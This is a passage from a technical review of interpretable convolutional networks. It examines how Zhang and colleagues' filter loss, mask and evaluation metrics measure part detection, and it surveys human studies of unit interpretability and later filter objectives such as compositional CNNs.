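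A more serious problem with these figures is that Zhang and colleagues calculated them after the mask had removed activations far from the peak. Suppose a bird's head covers 100 units of area, and a filter's active region there also covers 100 units, 40 of which are on the head. The overlap score is 40/160 = 0.25, so the filter passes. If the filter also fires on another 100 units at the foot, the score drops to 40/260 = 0.15 and the filter fails. In an interpretable network, the mask deletes the activation at the foot before anyone measures the overlap, so the same filter passes.

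Some of the improvement could therefore appear even if training had not changed the filters. Applying the mask to an ordinary network's feature maps and recalculating the score would have been an easy check, but Zhang and colleagues report no such test. They also give no part interpretability scores for networks trained with the mask but without the loss. The rise from 0.495 to 0.770 is good evidence that the masked maps match labelled parts better, but weak evidence that the filters themselves do, and it does not show what the loss contributed.

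### Distance from landmarks

Location instability uses only the position of a filter's highest peak. Zhang and Zhu give the example of a filter for shoulders. If it always fires on the shoulder, the distance from its peak to the animal's head should hardly change from one photograph to the next. For landmark $k$ in image $I$, the distance as a fraction of the image's diagonal is

$$d_I(p_k,\hat\mu) = \frac{\lVert p_k - p(\hat\mu)\rVert}{\sqrt{w^2+h^2}}, \qquad D_{f,k} = \sqrt{\operatorname{var}_I\big[d_I(p_k,\hat\mu)\big]}$$

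where $p(\hat\mu)$ is the position of the peak in the image, $p_k$ is the position of the landmark, and $w$ and $h$ are the image's width and height. $D_{f,k}$ is the standard deviation of this distance. If the distances in three photographs are 0.10, 0.12 and 0.11, it is 0.008. If they are 0.05, 0.30 and 0.20, it is 0.103. Averaging over all filters and landmarks gives the network's location instability.

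For each filter and landmark, Zhang and colleagues used the 100 photographs that show the landmark and activate the filter most. In their earlier work on the explanatory graph, they used 20. The landmarks were the head and front legs for the ILSVRC animals, the head, neck and torso for VOC Part, and the head, back and tail for the Caltech birds. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) lists the 15 bird labels, which include the beak, crown, forehead, nape and throat but no head, so Zhang and colleagues presumably derived the head's position from one or more of these.

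This measure does not depend on how large a region each activation represents, which is difficult to estimate. A filter can score well for a part with no name, such as half a head, and distances stay the same when an animal faces the other way. However, the measure assumes that the animal is fairly rigid. The journal version gives the example of a snake, whose head-to-tail distance changes as it moves. The measure also ignores all but the strongest activations, so a filter could fire weakly on other parts in other photographs without affecting its score. Zhang and colleagues call the evaluation of interpretability an open problem.

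On VOC Part, location instability fell from 0.139 to 0.096 for VGG-16. In a square photograph 224 pixels wide, the typical variation in distance fell from 44 pixels to 30. This 14-pixel difference is slightly less than the width of one cell in the feature map. The improvement was larger on the Caltech birds, where the best result was VGG-M's drop from 0.148 to 0.065.

The two measures rank the networks differently. Among the four interpretable networks on VOC Part, VGG-16 had the highest part interpretability but also the highest instability. VGG-S had by far the lowest part interpretability, but its instability of 0.089 was almost the same as AlexNet's and VGG-M's. Low instability evidently doesn't guarantee a good match with the labelled parts.

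For networks that classify several animals, the scoring method favored the ordinary filters. Zhang and colleagues scored each interpretable filter on its target category, but each ordinary filter on whichever category gave it the lowest instability. The interpretable filters were still more stable. For VGG-16 with separate yes-or-no outputs, their instability was 0.073, compared with 0.128 for the ordinary filters.

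### The extra layer, the mask and the loss

The journal version includes two kinds of control network. Both have an extra convolutional layer and are trained without the information loss, but only the second kind has the mask. The table shows location instability in the top layer for networks each trained on a single VOC Part animal category.

| Network | Ordinary | With extra layer | With extra layer and mask | With extra layer, mask and loss |
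|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.140 | 0.136 | 0.089 | 0.088 |
| VGG-16 | 0.139 | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| VGG-M | 0.141 | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.088 |
| VGG-S | 0.139 | 0.127 | 0.090 | 0.089 |

The mask makes the biggest difference in every network. Adding the loss lowers instability by 0.001 or 0.002 in three networks and raises it by 0.002 in VGG-16, where it was slightly higher for four of the six animals. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much these figures vary between training runs, so differences this small could easily be noise.

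On the other two collections, Zhang and colleagues tested the extra layer alone but did not report top-layer results for the mask without the loss. The extra layer had a surprisingly large effect on the Caltech birds. It lowered VGG-16's instability from 0.137 to 0.097, about two thirds of the total drop to 0.076. In the other three networks, it accounted for 40% to 60% of the drop. The main tables of the 2017 paper compare only ordinary and fully interpretable networks, and their captions point to the supplementary material for other structural changes.

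An ordinary layer might have this effect for two reasons, neither of them tested. The first is that its weights start fresh and adapt to a single kind of animal, whereas the original top layer starts with weights learned for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The second is that it widens the receptive field. In VGG-16, the theoretical field grows from 196 to 228 pixels, slightly more than the width of the whole photograph. A filter that takes in the whole animal may have a steadier peak simply because it responds to the animal's overall position.

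The mask's effect is easier to understand. According to both papers, the mask is centred on the feature map's highest peak, so masking a map leaves its peak where it was. The mask therefore can't lower location instability just by cleaning up the maps before measurement, as it can with part interpretability. It has to act through the network. The mask on the lower interpretable layer reduces each of that layer's maps to a small area around one peak, so the top layer receives much more concentrated input. During training, the classification loss also passes gradients back only through the area the mask keeps. Both effects could make a filter settle on one place even without the filter loss.

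The experiments may not have placed the mask this way. Wen Shen and others released a PyTorch version of the code under the account name ada-shen (2020), and it centres the mask on the average position of all activations, weighted by their strength. If a filter fires equally strongly on a beak in row 4, column 9 and on a foot in row 12, column 8, the centre falls in row 8. Both peaks are then at least four steps away, outside the positive part of the template, so the mask deletes both.

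A mask like this would strongly push a filter to fire in only one place, since the rest of the network would otherwise receive nothing from it. The mask could also shift the highest remaining activation towards the middle of the animal, and so lower the measured instability without making the filter more consistent. It is unclear whether the published figures come from a mask at the peak or at the average position.

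### Where the loss makes a difference

Zhang and colleagues also compared the filters in the first of VGG-16's two interpretable layers, where the loss had a larger effect than the mask.

| Collection | Ordinary | Mask only | Mask and loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC Part | 0.139 | 0.134 | 0.126 |
| ILSVRC Animal-Part | 0.142 | 0.136 | 0.118 |

All three versions have the extra layer above the filters in question. The loss accounts for about 60% of the improvement on VOC Part and 75% on the ILSVRC animals. It lowered the average for all 30 ILSVRC animals, by between 0.002 (lobsters) and 0.047 (zebras). Since each animal had its own network, this is very unlikely to be a coincidence. On VOC Part, five of the six animals improved, and cats did slightly worse.

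This is the best evidence that the information loss helps with part detection, but the effect is small. With the mask and the loss, the filters in this layer reached 0.126 on VOC Part. An ordinary extra layer on top of VGG-16, without the mask or the loss, reached 0.125.

The difference between the two layers would make sense if the mask and the loss have partly the same effect. Filters in the first interpretable layer receive unmasked input from the layers below, so they can still respond to many parts of the photograph, and the loss can suppress the extra responses. By the time the activations reach the top layer, the first mask has already removed most of what the loss would suppress. This is only a guess, and checking it would require a network with the loss but without the mask, which Zhang and colleagues did not report.

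### Semantic purity

The loss has its largest effect on semantic purity, the share of activation that falls in the positive region around the highest peak:

$$\text{purity} = \frac{\sum_f\sum_{ij} x_{ij}\;\mathbf{1}\big(T_{\hat\mu,ij} > 0\big)}{\sum_f\sum_{ij} x_{ij}}$$

Zhang and colleagues measured purity before applying the mask, so the mask cannot improve the score by deleting activations. On VOC Part, adding the loss to a VGG-16 with the mask raised average purity from 0.370 to 0.566. Purity rose from 0.253 to 0.465 in VGG-M and from 0.217 to 0.406 in VGG-S, and the results on the ILSVRC animals were similar.

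For comparison, a feature map with the same activation in every cell has a purity of about 0.13, because the positive region covers 25 of the 196 cells. So the networks without the loss already had fairly concentrated maps, and the loss concentrated them considerably more. Even with the loss, 43% of the activation in VGG-16 and 59% in VGG-S fell outside the region around the peak, so these maps are still far from the ideal of a single peak.

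Purity is also very close to what the loss optimises, since a training step usually raises activations where the template is positive and lowers them elsewhere. A rise in purity therefore shows that the optimisation worked. Zhang and colleagues take it as a sign that a filter represents a single part, but purity only measures concentration within each photograph. A filter that fires on the head in half the photographs and on the feet in the other half could have a purity of 1.

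There are two smaller complications. First, the formula sums the activations of all filters before dividing, so the strongest filters influence the result most, and the loss makes activations much stronger. Second, in the journal version, Zhang and colleagues adjusted the template's slope $\beta$ during training but do not give its final values. A smaller $\beta$ makes the positive region larger and purity higher. With $\beta = 3$ instead of 4, for instance, the region would grow from 25 cells to 41, and a completely even map would score 0.21.

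### Target categories and other categories

The loss also makes filters more specific to their target category. In networks with separate yes-or-no outputs, the filters' average peak on other categories was 34% of their peak on the target category without the loss and 7% with it in VGG-M. In VGG-S, the share fell from 43% to 33%. The networks with and without the loss all had the mask, so we can attribute the difference to the loss. The effect was smaller when the networks had to pick one of the six animals. In VGG-M, the share fell from 23% to 18%.

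This is the purpose of the negative template, and it is weak evidence that the filters settle on object parts, since a filter for whole birds would do just as well as a filter for beaks.

### A filter that always peaks in the same place

We can't tell whether an instability of 0.09 is good without knowing how a filter that tracked nothing would score, and Zhang and colleagues did not include that baseline. It matters because, in the single-animal experiments, they cropped each photograph to the animal's bounding box. The animal fills the frame, so its head and torso tend to be in similar places across photographs.

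A rough calculation from the definition, not a published result, gives an idea of the scale. If a filter's peak is always at the exact centre of a square crop and a landmark is equally likely to be anywhere in the crop, the standard deviation of the distance between them is 0.101 of the diagonal. If the peak is also equally likely to be anywhere, independently of the landmark, the standard deviation is 0.175 of the diagonal.

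Ordinary filters score about 0.14, which is better than a randomly placed peak but worse than one fixed at the centre. The interpretable filters on VOC Part score between 0.088 and 0.096, only slightly better than the fixed peak. Real landmarks are probably less scattered than this calculation assumes, since a torso, for example, is usually near the middle of its animal. A fixed peak might therefore score below 0.1 on real photographs and could match the interpretable filters.

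A convolutional filter can't be tied directly to a fixed position, because its weights are the same everywhere, but it could peak near the middle of the crop by responding to the animal's body as a whole. Zhang and colleagues also added zeros around the edges of the feature maps, which could give filters some information about where the border is. The explanatory graph, whose nodes have expected positions built in, also reached a low instability without any filter loss.

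Zhang and colleagues published pictures of individual filters' active regions in several photographs each, and in these the regions follow a part, usually the head, from place to place. This is some evidence that interpretable filters don't just stay in the middle of the image, but the pictures are only examples and don't show how typical such filters are.

A later paper by Shen and colleagues contains a control that would help. They measured how a filter's active area is divided among labelled regions such as the head, torso, legs and background, and used the entropy of these shares as a measure of inconsistency. A filter that fires only on heads has an entropy of zero. As a baseline, they shuffled an ordinary network's feature maps among the photographs, which keeps the usual positions of the activations but breaks any link with what is in the picture. The real maps of ordinary networks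 were hardly more consistent than the shuffled ones.

This suggests that position explains most of the consistency that ordinary filters have by this measure. It doesn't necessarily contradict the finding by Zhou and colleagues that many ordinary filters have a recognisable theme, because they looked only at the 60 regions that activated each filter most. Shen and colleagues shuffled only the maps of ordinary networks. Shuffling the maps of an interpretable network and recalculating its location instability would show how much of the improvement also comes from position.

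### Replication

No independent team appears to have published a replication of these measurements. Shen and colleagues trained interpretable CNNs based on other designs, including ResNet-18, and compared them with their own newer method. But Quanshi Zhang is the corresponding author of that paper, so it is not an independent test. Some of its figures for the interpretable VGG-16 are also identical to those from 2017, which suggests that the team copied them instead of retraining the network.

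The PyTorch code from ada-shen includes scripts for calculating location instability, which should make replication fairly easy, but the release contains no results. Wen Shen, who led its development, was later first author of the 2021 paper with Zhang. *PICNN* (2023), from another group, includes two later methods for training interpretable filters in its comparison but leaves out the original network.

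## What do the filters correspond to in human terms?

Overlap scores and location instability measure how steadily a filter fires near labelled parts, but they don't name the filter. To name them, Zhang and colleagues looked at filters from six interpretable CNNs, each trained on one VOC Part animal, and labelled each filter with the part it seemed to represent. The table gives percentages of the labelled filters.

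| Part | Bird | Cat | Cow | Dog | Horse | Sheep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole head | 19.2 | – | – | – | 15.4 | – |
| Eye | – | 55.8 | 30.8 | 11.5 | – | 7.7 |
| Nose and mouth | – | 32.7 | 15.4 | 3.8 | – | 19.2 |
| Ear and horn | – | 1.9 | – | 17.3 | – | 17.3 |
| Side of the face | – | – | 9.6 | – | – | – |
| Neck | 21.2 | – | – | 5.8 | – | – |
| Torso | 36.5 | 3.8 | 32.7 | 38.5 | 75.0 | 52.0 |
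| Wing | 11.5 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Leg | – | 5.8 | 11.5 | 23.1 | – | – |
| Foot | 5.8 | – | – | – | 9.6 | 3.8 |
| Hip and tail | 5.8 | – | – | – | – | – |

These percentages are all within a tenth of a percentage point of a multiple of 1/52, and the implied counts add up to 52 for every animal, so Zhang and colleagues probably labelled 52 filters per network. If they used VGG networks, that is about a tenth of the filters in the top layer. They don't explain how they chose the filters, so the table may show the clearest ones.

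In the same paper, they write that interpretable CNNs usually encode the heads of animals. Their labels only partly support this. If we count eyes, noses, ears and faces as parts of the head, heads account for 90% of the labelled filters for cats, 56% for cows, 44% for sheep, 33% for dogs, 19% for birds and 15% for horses. Across all six animals, heads make up 43% of the labelled filters and torsos 40%.

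"Torso" is also a less informative label than "eye". The torso fills much of a cropped photograph, so a filter that responds to the whole animal would probably get this label too. Three quarters of the horse filters may therefore represent something closer to the whole horse than to a part of it. Even "eye" may be too precise, because in an ordinary VGG-16 the region that mainly affects a top-layer activation is nearly half as wide as the photograph and could easily include most of a cat's face.

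Zhang and colleagues report no such labels for ordinary networks, so we can't tell from the table whether the new training made filters easier to name. They also don't report whether a second person would have chosen the same names.

### Parts without names

Every column of the table adds up to 100%, so every labelled filter got the name of a part. Yet Zhang and colleagues also write that in most cases a filter may represent a part that has no name, such as the head and neck together, or the area where the torso meets the tail. A filter may also cover only a fraction of a named part. This is expected because the training uses no information about where people draw the line between a neck and a torso. The names in the table are probably the closest available words, and one of them, "hip and tail", combines two parts.

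The overlap test hides this problem because its threshold is low. Suppose a bird's head covers 100 units of area. A filter that fires on half of the head and nowhere else has an overlap score of 50/100 = 0.5. A filter whose active region also covers 100 units, half on the head and half on the neck, scores 50/150 = 0.33. Both scores exceed the threshold of 0.2, so both filters count as head detectors, although neither represents a head. Zhang and colleagues accept this and explain that they chose a loose criterion because filters need not match named parts. A high score for part interpretability is therefore weak evidence that the part's name describes the filter.

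These filters also have difficulty representing some concepts that people find natural, such as the eye in general. Zhang and colleagues assume that different kinds of animal share no parts, reasoning that the eyes of cats and dogs have different surroundings. Because each filter has a single target category, a network that classifies both animals would need separate filters for cat eyes and dog eyes.

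The penalty for repeated peaks discourages filters from representing textures such as fur and backgrounds such as sky. It should also discourage filters for repeated parts such as legs, but 23% of the labelled dog filters were for legs, so it evidently doesn't rule them out. Tails appear in the table only for birds, and only together with the hip. The template's diamond shape may be one reason, but tails may also be rare because they are often hidden or don't help to identify the animal.

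However, the loss would not penalize a filter for the short piece of branch under a perching bird's feet, because that filter would have one compact peak in each photograph, like a filter for the feet.

The names describe what a filter does in photographs of its own animal. Zhang and colleagues also took photographs that a network had wrongly classified as showing the animal and marked the regions that its filters had wrongly detected as parts. They published only a few examples, so it is unclear how often a filter labelled "eye" fires on something else.

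### Groups that people can learn

A filter is consistent if it fires on the same thing in different photographs, and nameable if a short description is enough to predict where it fires. The classifier uses the filter if the class scores depend on its activations. A filter can have any one of these properties without the others, so each needs its own test.

Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020), in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, devised separate tests for the first two. They studied groups of photographs that networks had formed without class labels, so these concepts were unsupervised in a stricter sense than the interpretable CNN's. One network, SeLa, sorts ImageNet photographs into 3,000 groups during training. For another, MoCo, they used the K-means algorithm to make 3,000 groups after training. They note that the photographs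 that activate a filter above some threshold would also form a group, so the same tests would work for filters.

In the first test, a crowd worker saw ten photographs from a group and chose which of two new ones belonged with them. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The second test replaced the ten photographs with a short written description. Each test had 20 tasks per group, and three people answered each task.

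Laina and colleagues also measured how well each group matched ImageNet's 1,000 labels:

$$\Pi = 1 - \frac{H}{\log 1000}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the labels in the group. This label purity is 1 if every photograph has the same label. At 0.8 the group is as mixed as one with four equally common labels, and at 0.5 as mixed as one with 32. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the SeLa groups. A "similar" alternative means that the wrong photograph came from the most similar other group.

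| Label purity | Ten examples, random alternative | Ten examples, similar alternative | Written description, random alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 71.8 | 55.3 | 84.2 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 97.2 | 71.8 | 94.3 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 98.0 | 65.3 | 95.8 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 98.8 | 72.2 | 98.8 |

When the alternative was random, people did almost as well on groups with a purity of 0.5 to 0.8 as on ImageNet's own classes, where they reached 99.0%. So a group can be clear to people without matching any label in a standard collection. One SeLa group contained beach volleyball and another indoor volleyball, while ImageNet has a single label for volleyball. Likewise, a filter that has a low overlap with labelled parts may still be meaningful.

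For the least pure SeLa groups, descriptions worked better than examples. Laina and colleagues say a description such as "low quality photo" can convey a group more clearly than a few pictures. Consistency and nameability are related, but neither is simply a weaker form of the other.

The similar alternatives were much harder, with accuracy between 55% and 75% across both networks. This is partly because the networks had split many subjects into several groups, with three times as many groups as ImageNet has labels. The interpretable CNN may have the same problem. If 29 of the 52 labelled cat filters are for eyes, the word "eye" doesn't distinguish them, and a person might not be able to tell them apart even after seeing examples.

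### What people understand about single units

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested how well people understand single units, which in a CNN are filters. The study used more than 1,900 crowd workers and 767 units from nine image classifiers, including ResNet-50 and the 2014 network GoogLeNet (InceptionV1). In each trial, a worker saw nine pictures that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. When the examples were photographs, workers were right about 80% of the time for every network, and larger networks and training sets did not improve their accuracy.

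This result is weaker than it looks, because the two new photographs came from the extremes. One activated the unit about as strongly as any photograph in ImageNet, and the other about as weakly. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test for two of the networks with less extreme photographs. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, where a photograph still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of photographs do. People had evidently understood what the images that activated the unit most strongly had in common, but much less of its general behaviour.

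People can also get the right answer without understanding the unit. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the nine strongly activating pictures with pictures from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. For ResNet-50, participants still did better than guessing, with 60.0% correct, because they could rule out whichever new photograph resembled the weakly activating pictures. Their score with the original pictures was 83%, only 23 points above what people can achieve by elimination.

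Their own test gave participants no answer options to eliminate. Participants saw nine pictures with heatmaps of where a feature fires, then clicked where they expected it to fire in a new picture. Other participants described the feature in their own words. The features came from six vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches instead of running filters over it. Each feature was a combination of units found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. After quality checks, 377 people remained.

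On a scale where random clicking scores 50, the median score ranged from 71 for a network called DINOv2 to 86 for a transformer trained on class labels. The networks whose features people could locate also tended to be those whose features they could describe. Confidence was a poor guide, since people were most confident about their descriptions of DINOv2's features, at 3.68 out of 5, but agreed least with each other about what those features were. The names that Zhang and colleagues gave their filters need a similar check, because a label can seem obvious to the person who chose it and still be wrong.

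Do people understand a filter better if it fires in one small area? This matters because concentrating activations is what the filter loss does best. Colin and colleagues measured concentration with an index that is 0 for an even map and 1 for a map with a single active pixel:

$$\text{concentration} = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert x\rVert_1 / \lVert x\rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pixels, $\lVert x\rVert_1$ is the sum of the values and $\lVert x\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. In a 14 × 14 map with 25 equally active cells, the index would be $(14-5)/13 \approx 0.69$. People could locate features better (a rank correlation of 0.91) and describe them more plausibly (0.99) in networks whose features were more concentrated.

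That is encouraging for the filter loss, but the correlations compare only six networks, which also differ in their training. Zimmermann and colleagues compared individual units and found no reliable relationship between how concentrated a unit's activation was and how well people understood it. We therefore don't yet know whether making a given filter more concentrated would make it easier to understand.

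Automated measures don't settle this either. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, compared several common measures of sparse autoencoder features for images, such as how few features are active at once. They also developed a score in which a language model proposes a concept from captions of image patches and a feature's activations, and a model then uses that concept to predict the activations on other images. None of the established measures correlated with this score or with one another. The comparison did not include semantic purity, but the result is a reason not to treat semantic purity as a measure of human understanding.

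### How much a name explains

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues tested whether a name describes a unit across all images rather than just those that activate it most strongly. They used five automatic methods to name 100 random units from a late layer of ResNet-50 and 100 from a vision transformer. Crowd workers then marked which photographs contained the named concept. Each name's score was the correlation between the concept's presence and the unit's activation, so a name that predicted the activation perfectly would score 1.

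For ResNet-50, the best method had an average correlation of 0.18 or 0.21, depending on how Oikarinen and colleagues combined the workers' answers. For the transformer, the average was 0.15 or 0.24. A correlation of 0.21 means that the name accounts for about 4% of the variation in a unit's activation. Errors by the workers, who were wrong about 13% of the time in a pilot test, probably lowered the scores somewhat. A yes-or-no concept also can't account for differences in activation between two photographs that both contain it. Even so, a single name evidently leaves out most of what an ordinary unit does.

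Several concepts describe a unit better than one does. In an automated version of the test, one naming method scored 0.18 for ResNet-50 with a single concept and 0.29 with a weighted combination of about four. We would expect this if many units respond to several things.

If an interpretable filter represents one part of one animal, it should do better on this kind of test than an ordinary filter. None of these human studies included an interpretable CNN, so this advantage has not been tested with people. The clicking test would be a good way to test it. A person would see the filter's active region in nine bird photographs, then click where they expect it to fire in a tenth.

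### Whether the classifier uses the filter

Even a consistent filter with an accurate name may not influence the network's answer. Oikarinen and colleagues distinguish between explaining what activates a unit and explaining how the unit affects the output, and their test covers only what activates it.

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compared single filters in ResNet-50 and VGG-16 with combinations of filters, in three experiments with 481 people. People recognised the common pattern more reliably in the combinations, especially in deeper layers, which is where the interpretable CNN has its special filters. To test only units that take part in a network's decisions, the study used a common estimate of a unit's influence, which multiplies its activation by the rate at which the class score changes with that activation. A filter with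 an activation of 100 contributes 2 if the score rises by 0.02 for each unit of activation, but a filter with an activation of 300 contributes nothing if the score doesn't change with its activation.

One advantage of the interpretable CNN is that its mask shows which small area of each filter's feature map the classifier receives for each photograph, though not how much weight the classifier gives that area.

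Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence about this weight in charts of how much different parts contributed to individual predictions. The charts, made with a method that Quanshi Zhang had developed with other colleagues, are only examples. They also found that a single interpretable filter separates birds from other images fairly well, which shows that its activation is informative, but the classifier could still rely on other filters. They don't report a more direct test, which would be to switch off every filter labelled "eye" in the cat network and compare the loss of accuracy with the effect of switching off the same number of other filters.

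Even when a filter is correctly named, it is useful to know that the classifier uses it. Zhang and colleagues mention a network that used the eyes to predict whether a person in a photograph was wearing lipstick. An eye filter in such a network could be consistent, correctly named and important to the answer, and someone who knew this would see that the network was relying on the wrong part of the face.

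## How did later methods change the filter objective?

In 2018, Quanshi Zhang and his colleagues reused the filter loss unchanged in two projects, one to explain an existing network and the other to trace a network's answers back to object parts. Most later methods replaced the loss, either because its templates allow only compact parts or because their developers wanted filters that represent classes.

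### A second network as an explanation

The interpretable CNN was less accurate than an ordinary one at recognising a single kind of animal, and anyone who already has a good network would need to retrain it. Zhang and colleagues therefore left the original network (the "performer") alone and attached a second one (the "explainer"). The explainer takes feature maps from a high layer of the performer and sends them along two tracks. The interpretable track has two convolutional layers with masks and the filter loss. The ordinary track has neither, so it can carry textures and whatever else the part filters leave out. A learned weight $p$ mixes the two outputs:

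$$x_{\text{enc}} = p\,x_{\text{interp}} + (1-p)\,x_{\text{ordin}}$$

Two further layers then try to reproduce the performer's own later features from this mixture. The loss for one image is

$$\sum_l \lambda_l \lVert x_l - x_l^* \rVert^2 \;-\; \eta \log p \;+\; \sum_f \lambda_f\, \text{Loss}_f$$

where $x_l^*$ are the performer's features in layer $l$, $x_l$ is the reconstruction and $\text{Loss}_f$ is the filter loss. The middle term rewards a large $p$, so that as much as possible passes through the part filters.

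In the VGG networks, $p$ ended up between about 0.8 and 0.96. Zhang and colleagues conclude that part filters can express most of what the performer encodes, but this is weak evidence because the loss directly pushes $p$ up. A better test is to feed the reconstructed features back into the performer and see how well it classifies. With six animals, VGG-16's error rate (averaged over yes-or-no decisions) barely changed, from 2.03% to 2.17%. With a single animal, it rose from 1.34% to 6.12%, which is worse than the 4.61% of an interpretable CNN. The performer's own accuracy is unchanged, but the explanation evidently leaves out something the performer uses.

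On VOC Part, the explainer's filters had a location instability between 0.090 and 0.097, about the same as in the interpretable CNN. On the Caltech birds, the VGG-16 explainer reached 0.049, compared with 0.076 for the interpretable CNN. The explainer uses masks as well as the filter loss, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test it without the loss, so we can't tell how much the loss contributed.

The paper describes the training as free of class labels, but the algorithm in its appendix assigns each filter a target category and applies the negative template to photographs of other categories. The algorithm therefore needs class labels, although the performer's predictions could probably supply them.

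### Tracing an answer to parts

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, asked how much each part filter contributes to the network's answer. They started from an interpretable CNN. The layers after its filters compute only weighted sums and ReLU steps, so for any one photograph the class score is a linear function of the activations. Each filter should have only one peak, so they summarised its feature map as a single number $x_d$:

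$$y \approx \sum_d g_d\, x_d + b$$

Here $g_d$ is the rate at which the score $y$ changes with filter $d$, and $g_d x_d$ is that filter's contribution to the score. A perched bird might get most of its score from head filters, and a flying bird from wing filters.

The values of $g_d$ differ between photographs, so the algorithm looks for common patterns. It begins with one node per photograph of the animal and repeatedly merges two nodes into one with shared weights. It stops when further merging would make the tree worse at distinguishing the animal from other images by more than the added simplicity is worth. Nodes near the top of the resulting tree describe common ways of reaching the answer, and each leaf describes a single photograph.

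Filters need part names before their contributions can be reported as contributions of parts. For VOC Part and the Caltech birds, Zhang and colleagues named each filter after the nearest labelled part, so even a filter that fires halfway between two parts gets a name.

For VGG-16 on VOC Part, the first level below the root had an average of 3.8 nodes. Classifying with these nodes alone gave 94.2% accuracy, compared with 95.4% for the network. But they gave poor estimates of individual filters' contributions. The overlap between the estimated and actual contributions was 0.22, where 1 is a perfect match, and it reached 0.67 only at a level with about 360 nodes.

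The estimates for whole parts look better. Zhang and colleagues deleted the activations of all filters for one part and measured how much the class score fell. For birds, the estimates from the first level were off by an average of 1.3% of the score. However, their formula as printed averages signed errors, so overestimates and underestimates could cancel out. They also don't report how much the score fell, which would show how much the network relies on each part.

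### Comparing filters with each other

To cover parts of any shape, regions such as the sky, and networks with skip connections, Shen and colleagues designed the compositional CNN, which uses no templates, no mask and no mutual information. It divides the filters of a layer into $K$ groups. Filters in the same group should fire on the same thing, and filters in different groups on different things. The similarity of two filters is

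$$s_{ij} = \rho_{ij} + 1$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between their feature maps across the training images. The calculation first subtracts each filter's average map, so two filters don't count as similar merely because both usually fire near the middle of the picture. The loss is

$$\text{Loss} = -\left(\frac{W_1}{T_1} + \dots + \frac{W_K}{T_K}\right)$$

$W_k$ is the sum of the similarities between each filter in group $k$ and every filter in that group, including itself. $T_k$ is the sum of the similarities between each filter in group $k$ and every filter in the layer.

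For four filters in two groups of two, each fraction is $8/12$ and the loss is −1.33 if the filters in each group are identical and the groups are uncorrelated. If no two filters are correlated, each fraction is $6/10$ and the loss is −1.2. If all four are identical, each fraction is $8/16$ and the loss is −1. The loss therefore favours filters that resemble others in their group and differ from the rest.

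Training also has to find the groups. For fixed network weights, finding the best grouping is a spectral clustering problem, which means dividing items so that little similarity crosses the boundaries between groups. The algorithm alternates between adjusting the weights in one pass through the images and regrouping the filters. Shen and colleagues used five groups for a single animal and 16 for six animals. With several classes, they added a second loss of the same form that compares photographs instead of filters, so that photographs of the same class activate the same groups.

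The new loss doesn't ensure that a filter fires on the same part in every photograph. If both filters in a group fire on the head in one photograph and on the feet in the next, they still match each other perfectly, so the loss is as low as if both had fired on the head each time. (This follows from the formula; Shen and colleagues don't discuss it.) As in the interpretable CNN, consistency between photographs has to come from the shared weights and the classification loss.

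Shen and colleagues tested six networks, including residual networks and DenseNets, in which each layer receives the output of many earlier ones. The table compares these networks' accuracy on VOC Part, in percent, with that of the interpretable CNN.

| Task and network | Ordinary | Interpretable CNN | Compositional CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| One animal, VGG-16 | 98.66 | 95.39 | 97.12 |
| One animal, ResNet-18 | 97.77 | 93.30 | 96.90 |
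| One animal, DenseNet-121 | 98.29 | 96.55 | 97.52 |
| Six animals, VGG-16 | 89.71 | 91.60 | 87.51 |

The compositional CNN loses less accuracy than the interpretable CNN with a single animal, but only the interpretable CNN gains accuracy with six. An additional training method could help the compositional CNN. *Improving Network Interpretability via Explanation Consistency Evaluation* (2024) reports that one raised a compositional CNN's accuracy on the Caltech birds by 7.2%.

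Shen and colleagues measured a filter's inconsistency as the entropy of its active area across labelled regions. They plotted this against the share of the image that the filters cover. At the same coverage, the compositional CNN's filters were more consistent than those of the interpretable and ordinary networks.

This comparison favours the compositional CNN in two ways. First, a pixel counts as covered only if at least a fifth of the filters are active there, which is hard to achieve when each filter keeps one small area. Second, there were only four or five labelled regions for a single animal, including the background, so a filter that fires on grass in one photograph and sky in the next would count as perfectly consistent. The result is good evidence that the new filters cover more of the picture, but weaker evidence that they represent parts more cleanly.

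### Penalties without a mask

In *Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs* (2021), Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues objected to the interpretable CNN's mask because deleting activations could limit what a network can represent, so they used only penalties during training. They also grouped filters, but fixed the groups in advance and applied them in every convolutional layer.

Their method first converts each feature map into a soft map $\psi$ with values between 0 and 1, which give the probability that the filter is active at each position. The distance between two filters' soft maps is

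$$D(\psi_1,\psi_2) = \frac{2\lVert \psi_1-\psi_2\rVert_1}{\lVert\psi_1\rVert_1+\lVert\psi_2\rVert_1+\lVert\psi_1-\psi_2\rVert_1}$$

If the values are all 0 or 1, this distance equals one minus the IoU. For example, two filters that are each active in four cells and share two of them have a distance of $8/12$, or about 0.67. The first penalty is roughly the average of this distance over random pairs of filters in the same group.

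The second penalty is the average distance of a filter's activity from its centre:

$$L_s = \frac{\sum_j \psi_j \lVert j - c\rVert_2}{\sum_j \psi_j}, \qquad c = \frac{\sum_j j\,\psi_j}{\sum_j \psi_j}$$

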